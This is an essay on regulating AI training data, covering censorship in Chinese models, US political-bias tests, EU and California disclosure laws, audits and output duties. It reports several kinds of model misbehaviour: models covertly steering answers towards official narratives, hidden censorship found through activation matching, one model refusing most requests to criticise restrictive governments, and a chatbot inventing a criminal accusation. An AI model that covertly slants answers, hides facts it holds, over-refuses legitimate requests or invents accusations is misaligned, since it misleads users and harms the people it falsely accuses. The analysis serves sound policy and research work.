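CAISI is not neutral. When it published the DeepSeek results, the US Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Its scores also depend on which claims it counts as misleading party narratives. Still, its results point in the same direction as the academic work. Waight and colleagues compared answers from DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-4o, and found R1's more favourable to China for 99 percent of their prompts.

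Chinese models can also omit facts and repeat official phrases on subjects outside China. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian test in which DeepSeek was asked about the atrocities in Bucha, Ukraine. The model referred vaguely to international concern and added China's official position, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue."

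This kind of steering may be replacing open refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested three generations of one model family on politically sensitive questions. Refusals fell from 25 percent to zero, while an automated judge's score for steering towards official narratives rose to its maximum. The steering scores are rough, since human and AI judges agreed only a little over half the time on a related task with eight categories. The fall in refusals is clear, and it is consistent with the national standard's limit on refusing ordinary political questions.

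### Taking DeepSeek apart

DeepSeek's R1 is unusually useful for separating the causes because anyone can download it and compare it with the company's own service. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on the official app that monitor questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply about Tiananmen or Taiwan. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar filter in DeepSeek's programming interface. The researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 sensitive topics, and the service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

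The downloaded model avoids these subjects too, so at least part of the behaviour is in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a model that had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13 percent of them. This suggests that R1's additional training greatly increased the censorship. But almost any other model would look more open than R1 on prompts chosen because R1 censored them.

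Evidence from another Chinese company also points to post-training. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained a base version of Alibaba's Qwen to reproduce the finished model's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to every subject they tested except sensitive Chinese ones, where the two models still differed sharply. The same procedure on a pair of Llama models produced no such gap. This result is consistent with Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen 2.5 moved strongly towards China during post-training.

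If post-training is responsible, the withheld facts should still be in the model. Frank tested this by removing the pattern of internal activity that marks a question as politically sensitive. Three of the four models then gave accurate answers without being given any new facts, so filtering must not have removed the relevant history from their pretraining data. The fourth model often substituted the wrong historical events. Frank attributes this to facts and censorship being entangled inside that model, but gaps in its training data might have a similar effect.

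The effect of data filtering is the hardest to establish, because measuring it would require a second model trained on the unfiltered text. China Media Project found in 2024 that iFlytek's Spark chatbot could describe Zhong Nanshan, a doctor celebrated for his work during the SARS epidemic, but answered that it had no information about Jiang Yanyong, the doctor who exposed the official cover-up of SARS. That answer alone doesn't show whether Spark lacked the information or had been trained to answer that way.

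There is some direct evidence that regulators influence both companies' data choices and their content filters. According to the official account of Beijing's 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. Two other companies improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The account doesn't show how much either change affected the models' answers.

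Restrictions in the weights can also pass to models that other companies build, commonly through distillation, in which a new model is trained on an existing model's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT got the opposite result with a newer DeepSeek model. The original model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while CTGT's distilled version described "internment-type facilities".

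Both results may be right. CTGT designed its model for financial work, and a model that learns mainly from answers about options pricing is unlikely to pick up evasions about Xinjiang. CTGT tested only one pair of models. It also sells custom models, though it does not base them on Chinese ones.

Given this evidence, Chinese regulation probably affects what Chinese models say, mainly through post-training and filters on the service. The rules that fit this pattern are the bans on political content and the tests before release. None of the evidence suggests that the clause on true and accurate training data has made the models more truthful about politics.

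### Training text supplied by the state

Chinese state bodies also offer developers pre-approved text. China Media Project reported in 2024 that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had created several data sets for training AI. One was called the "mainstream values corpus", and others consisted of the paper's own articles. The national internet regulator had prepared a corpus on Xi Jinping's political thought, and provinces were planning collections of their own.

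One reason for these projects was a shortage of Chinese text. A data company owned by the *People's Daily* estimated that only 1.3 percent of the roughly five billion items available for training language models were in Chinese, and warned that relying on Western sources was politically risky. A scientist at a laboratory run by the newspaper compared training a model to raising a child, whose upbringing determines who they become.

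No law requires developers to use these collections, but the rules make them attractive. Text from the *People's Daily* is very unlikely to fail the tests for banned content, counts as domestic data, and reflects the "mainstream perception" that the national standard favours. A developer that collects forum posts instead has to check and filter them at its own expense.

The Llama 2 experiment suggests that even a fairly small collection like this could shift a model's answers. But Chinese developers do not publish how much of it they use, at what stage, or alongside what other text. If a company added it late in pretraining, or used it to write example answers, its influence could be much greater than its share of the corpus. If the company mixed it into trillions of words of web text, the effect might be hard to detect, especially since copies of the same articles are already widespread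 on the Chinese web.

### American tests of even-handedness

It is too early to look for similar effects in Europe, where Article 10 does not yet apply. In the United States, developers have published tests of political even-handedness.

In October 2025, OpenAI published its test, which scored answers to about 500 questions for five kinds of bias, such as presenting only one side or stating political opinions as the model's own. The questions covered 100 topics and were phrased from different political positions. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors.

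Anthropic followed in November with a test of 1,350 pairs of matching requests, such as for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and for one defending the Republicans'. A Claude model graded whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, Grok 4 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Claude's score as part of the industry's claim to neutrality.

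These tests are useful, but each company chose its own questions and used its own model as the judge. A high score also applies only to the disputes in the test. The Claude model that treated Democrats and Republicans alike 94 percent of the time also refused 59 percent of the Oversight Board's requests to criticise restrictive governments.

The dates make it hard to credit the federal rules with any improvement. Meta announced in April 2025 that it was reducing political bias in Llama 4 and that the model refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. President Trump signed the order on "woke AI" three months later. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests after the order but before Vought's memorandum explained how agencies should apply it. The GSA clause took effect only in October 2026.

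The order may have encouraged developers to publish, or to work harder on a problem they already knew about. They also had a commercial reason to do so, since users tend to trust neutral models more. Developers may even have influenced the government. In his memorandum, Vought suggests testing with matching political prompts, which Anthropic had done publicly a month earlier.

A researcher could get closer to an answer by asking many models the same questions, using versions released before the order and after each later rule. If the rules mattered, models from developers that sell to the US government should have changed more than models from other developers. The versions those developers supply to agencies might also differ from the ones they sell to everyone else. No known published study has made either comparison.

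## What could the law require instead?

A law can reduce the harm from false training data without requiring the data to be true. It could make developers describe their data, hold them responsible for their models' answers, set quality standards for data with a known use, or give auditors access to samples. The EU and California already require developers to describe their data. The other approaches are mostly proposals or apply only to some systems.

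### Publishing a description of the data

A disclosure rule requires the developer to describe the corpus truthfully but doesn't restrict what the corpus contains. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content when they release a model in the EU. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name their web crawlers, the large public data sets they used and any models on the market that generated their synthetic data. Providers give the size of their data only in very broad ranges and can keep the exact mix of sources secret.

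For assessing truth or balance, the most useful part should be the list of websites. The provider must list the domains in the top 10 percent by amount of content. Researchers could use the list to check a commercial corpus for the Pravda network or for state media, which Li and colleagues looked for in FineWeb. They still couldn't see how much text came from each site, and they would miss government-scripted articles that other sites had copied.

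No provider had published such a list by August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September, lists only kinds of site, such as "community and general-interest sites". It names one public data set, Common Crawl, without saying which snapshots OpenAI used. The training text came to more than 10 trillion tokens, and OpenAI filtered it "for quality and safety". The summary doesn't mention any check for false statements. The main text of the Commission's notice calls for a "summarised narrative form", while a footnote calls for a list of domains, so OpenAI could defend leaving out the list by pointing to the main text.

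The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain the method, which scores each summary on 242 points covering qualities such as completeness and clarity. They found only five summaries in January 2026. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80, plus 46 models that seem to need a summary and don't have one. The French company Pleias earned an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ on either. The lab grades only the documents, and for most models nobody outside the company can compare the summary with the training data.

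California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their data sets that addresses twelve topics, including sources, size, personal information and any cleaning. Accuracy is not among the twelve topics. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that an earlier version of the bill required a description of each data set, and that a developer might now try to comply by listing sources without linking them to particular data sets.

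OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. On accuracy, it mentions only "a variety of techniques" for processing data to improve the models. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

Shen, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that data transparency policies often miss their aims because legislators have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. They compare the policies to nutrition labels. The comparison suggests that training data disclosures lack information people can use. A shopper with diabetes can use a label that lists grams of sugar, but a disclosure of "general web content" doesn't help her judge whether a chatbot will be right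 about insulin.

Specialists could make better use of a detailed summary. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model needs to know which languages and kinds of source the model was trained on. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a court brief in which researchers argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data. That seems right, but most current summaries provide too little of this information. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the EU template for accepting broad ranges instead of requiring precise figures on size, composition and origin. Even identifying the Common Crawl snapshots by number would help, because anyone can download and search them.

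### The challenge to California's law

xAI, the developer of Grok, has sued to block AB 2013. It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. It also claims that California is indirectly trying to influence its models' viewpoints by targeting the data that goes into them.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026, in a ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He treated the summaries as information for consumers, who might want to know, for example, whether a developer had used certain medical data. He found no plan in the statute "to regulate or censor models based on the datasets". That defence would not cover a law requiring the data to be objective, which would probably be much harder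 to uphold in the United States.

The ruling was preliminary, and Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 remains in effect for now.

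Vague summaries both help and hurt California's case. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that if the state accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that the law takes its secrets. But a summary that reveals nothing valuable to a competitor may also reveal little to a consumer, which would make it harder for California to show, as it must, that the law serves a substantial public interest.

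In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute asks the court to apply a more relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI could nullify AI transparency laws beyond the training data law at issue.

### Holding developers responsible for answers

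*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes standards for what AI systems assert. People usually define a lie by the speaker's intent, which is hard to establish for a model, so the paper proposes banning "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where a current AI system could feasibly have recognised that.

A chatbot would clearly breach this standard if it dated the Battle of Waterloo to 1825, or if it invented a stranger's birthday when it could have answered "I don't know". If every reference book gave the same wrong date for a minor battle, a chatbot that repeated it would probably not be negligent. The standard can become stricter as systems improve. An error that a chatbot could catch only by searching the web might have been excusable in 2021, but most leading chatbots can now search.

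*Truthful AI* also calls for institutions to evaluate systems before and after release. An evaluator could do this without seeing any training data, by asking the model a set of questions, checking its answers against the evidence and investigating complaints from users. The tests would have to include practical tasks as well as direct questions, because Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can state a fact correctly and still get it wrong when applying it.

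In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that providers should have a legal duty to reduce "careless speech", their term for answers that sound helpful and confident but contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They are concerned with how small errors accumulate. One wrong citation may not harm anyone enough to justify a lawsuit, but millions of them could gradually degrade science and education.

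According to the University of Oxford (2024), that duty would require developers to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, explain their post-training, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into answers. A regulator could check that these features exist and test whether the confidence scores match how often the answers are right. Any fact-checking requirement should also set a minimum accuracy, since automated checkers still make many mistakes.

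Any output rule of this kind gives someone the power to decide what is true. *Truthful AI* itself warns that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. That power would be unusually broad, because a body that ruled on who shot down flight MH17 could change the answer in every chatbot in the country at once.

Wachter and colleagues want developers to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. These processes would help with some choices, such as who sits on the evaluating body and which subjects it covers. They can't settle factual questions, because a majority may believe a false claim. An elected government could also still appoint loyalists to the body.

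A better safeguard would be to limit the body to claims that a document or measurement can settle, such as whether a court convicted someone, and to exclude disputes over values. The law could also require the body to publish its questions and evidence after each round of tests, and let developers appeal to a court. Courts already rule on whether accusations are true in defamation cases, after hearing both sides.

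An output rule would also need a limit on refusals, like the one in China's standard, so that developers can't comply by having their models refuse every risky question.

### Quality standards for data with a known purpose

A legislator who still wants to regulate training data could limit the rule to data used for a specific task. In *A Legal Framework for AI Training Data* (2021), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker lays the foundations for rules on data quality that also take discrimination into account. These rules would not depend on whether data-protection law covers the data, which lawyers dispute.

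A purpose-based rule would require a developer to state what its AI system is for, decide which features of the training data matter for that use, and set a tolerable error rate for each. For example, the developer of a chatbot that advises pharmacists on doses might train it further on 20,000 questions with model answers. The developer might accept spelling mistakes in 5 percent of the answers but a wrong dose in almost none. An inspector could then sample a few hundred answers and compare the doses with the official product information.

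Article 10 of the AI Act takes a similar approach, but only for high-risk systems. A legislature could extend this approach to other specialised data sets, or to the documents that a chatbot searches when it answers. Those documents can matter as much as training data, yet the EU's public summary doesn't have to cover them unless the model actively learns from them.

A rule that depends on a model's purpose would not cover most of the web text used to train a general-purpose model, because such a model has no single purpose. The law could address this by placing the duty on whoever adapts the model for a particular job, since that company knows what the data should represent. A developer could also avoid the rule by describing the model's purpose narrowly, for instance by marketing a medical chatbot as entertainment. The law can deal with such evasion by looking at how the company sells the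 product and how customers use it.

Good specialised data won't stop a model from hallucinating, so the pharmacists' chatbot would still need to have its answers tested. *AI in EU Law* (Hacker, 2026) examines EU law separately for training, the model and its output. This separation is useful because faults at different stages may need different remedies.

### Records of origin and outside audits

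Developers could also record where each document came from and let outsiders check samples. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set have a "datasheet" describing how and why people made it. For a web-scale corpus, software could record each page's address, the date of collection, the filters the page passed and how many times the model trained on it.

Such records are often poor even for small public data sets. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 of them and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 percent. Commercial developers' accounts are even harder to check. Meta gave a California court a list of the magazines it had used to train its AI, which contained only nine issues from a 17-year period. The judge found that number "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave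 Judge Doubtful*. An auditor could have settled the question by searching a complete record of the data's origins.

The law could require an audit instead of a pass-or-fail test like China's. Auditors would draw claims at random, label each one true, false, undecidable or not factual, and publish the results with a margin of error. Suppose they checked 4,000 claims and found 200 false and 400 undecidable. The share of false claims would be between 5 and 15 percent, depending on how many of the undecidable claims were false, with a sampling error of about one percentage point at either end. Reporting the whole range is more honest than reporting a single figure, and buyers could compare developers without the law setting a pass mark.

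The auditor also needs to know that the sample came from the real corpus, because a developer could hand over data from a cleaner one. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described a possible check in 2023. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training, and the auditor repeats short stretches of training to see whether the results match the saved copies. This would be expensive for the largest models, but repeating even a few randomly chosen stretches would make cheating risky.

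Developers will object that their records are trade secrets. That is a strong argument against publishing them, but a weak one against showing them to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Sokhansanj notes that another California law, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. In the EU, the AI Office can already fine providers that respond to its requests for documents with incomplete or misleading information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

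Auditors would also be judging what is true, as under an output rule. They would have less power if a bad result led only to a published number, and if the law let two independent teams label the same sample and report where they disagreed.

### One false accusation under each rule

Suppose a local blog falsely reports that a councillor took bribes, and 299 other pages copy the story. All 300 end up in a corpus of a billion documents. A resident later asks a chatbot about the councillor, and it repeats the accusation.

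| Rule | Would it prevent the answer? | Would it detect the problem? | Would it provide a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | No | Very unlikely | No |
| Duty about outputs | Sometimes | Yes, once someone complains | Yes |
| Quality duty tied to a purpose | Only if the data has a relevant purpose | In a small data set | For that data set |
| Records and sample audits | Rarely | Yes, with a search for her name; almost never with a random sample | Partly |

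The public summary would do little to help the councillor, because a small blog might not be among the top 10 percent of domains, and developers have not been naming domains anyway. She could ask the company what it holds about her, but that may not help either. Researchers at two Californian universities sent such requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that none of the responses addressed the question about training data.

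A duty about outputs would help her most. Tests before release would probably not include a question about a minor politician, but they could check whether the model accuses people of crimes without a reliable source. If it does, the developer could fix the problem before anyone asks about her. After release, she could show the regulator that the story is false, and the regulator could order the developer to stop the chatbot from repeating it. The GDPR's accuracy principle may already allow such an order in Europe.

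Whether the developer was negligent is less certain. If the local newspaper had published a correction that a web search would find, a current chatbot should have caught the error. If all 300 pages agreed and nobody had contradicted them, the developer could reasonably argue that no current system would have caught it. The law should therefore require correction after a valid complaint even where the developer was not at fault, and reserve fines for negligence.

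The quality duty would depend on who runs the chatbot. If the town council had built it to answer questions about local government, using 2,000 documents it had chosen, the council would obviously need to check the claims about named officials. An inspector might well find the story. For a general chatbot trained on the web, the rule would probably not apply to the 300 pages.

A random audit would almost certainly miss 300 pages in a billion, and a search of the records would be far more effective. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace tool already finds word-for-word matches between an Olmo model's answer and its training data. With a similar tool, the developer could find the copies and remove them before training the next model. The current model would still need a filter or further training.

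If the chatbot invents the accusation, as ChatGPT did with Arve Hjalmar Holmen, checking the training data will not find it. A search of the records could show that no page contained the claim, so the developer would not need to delete accurate pages about the councillor. Only the duty about outputs would let her have the answer corrected.
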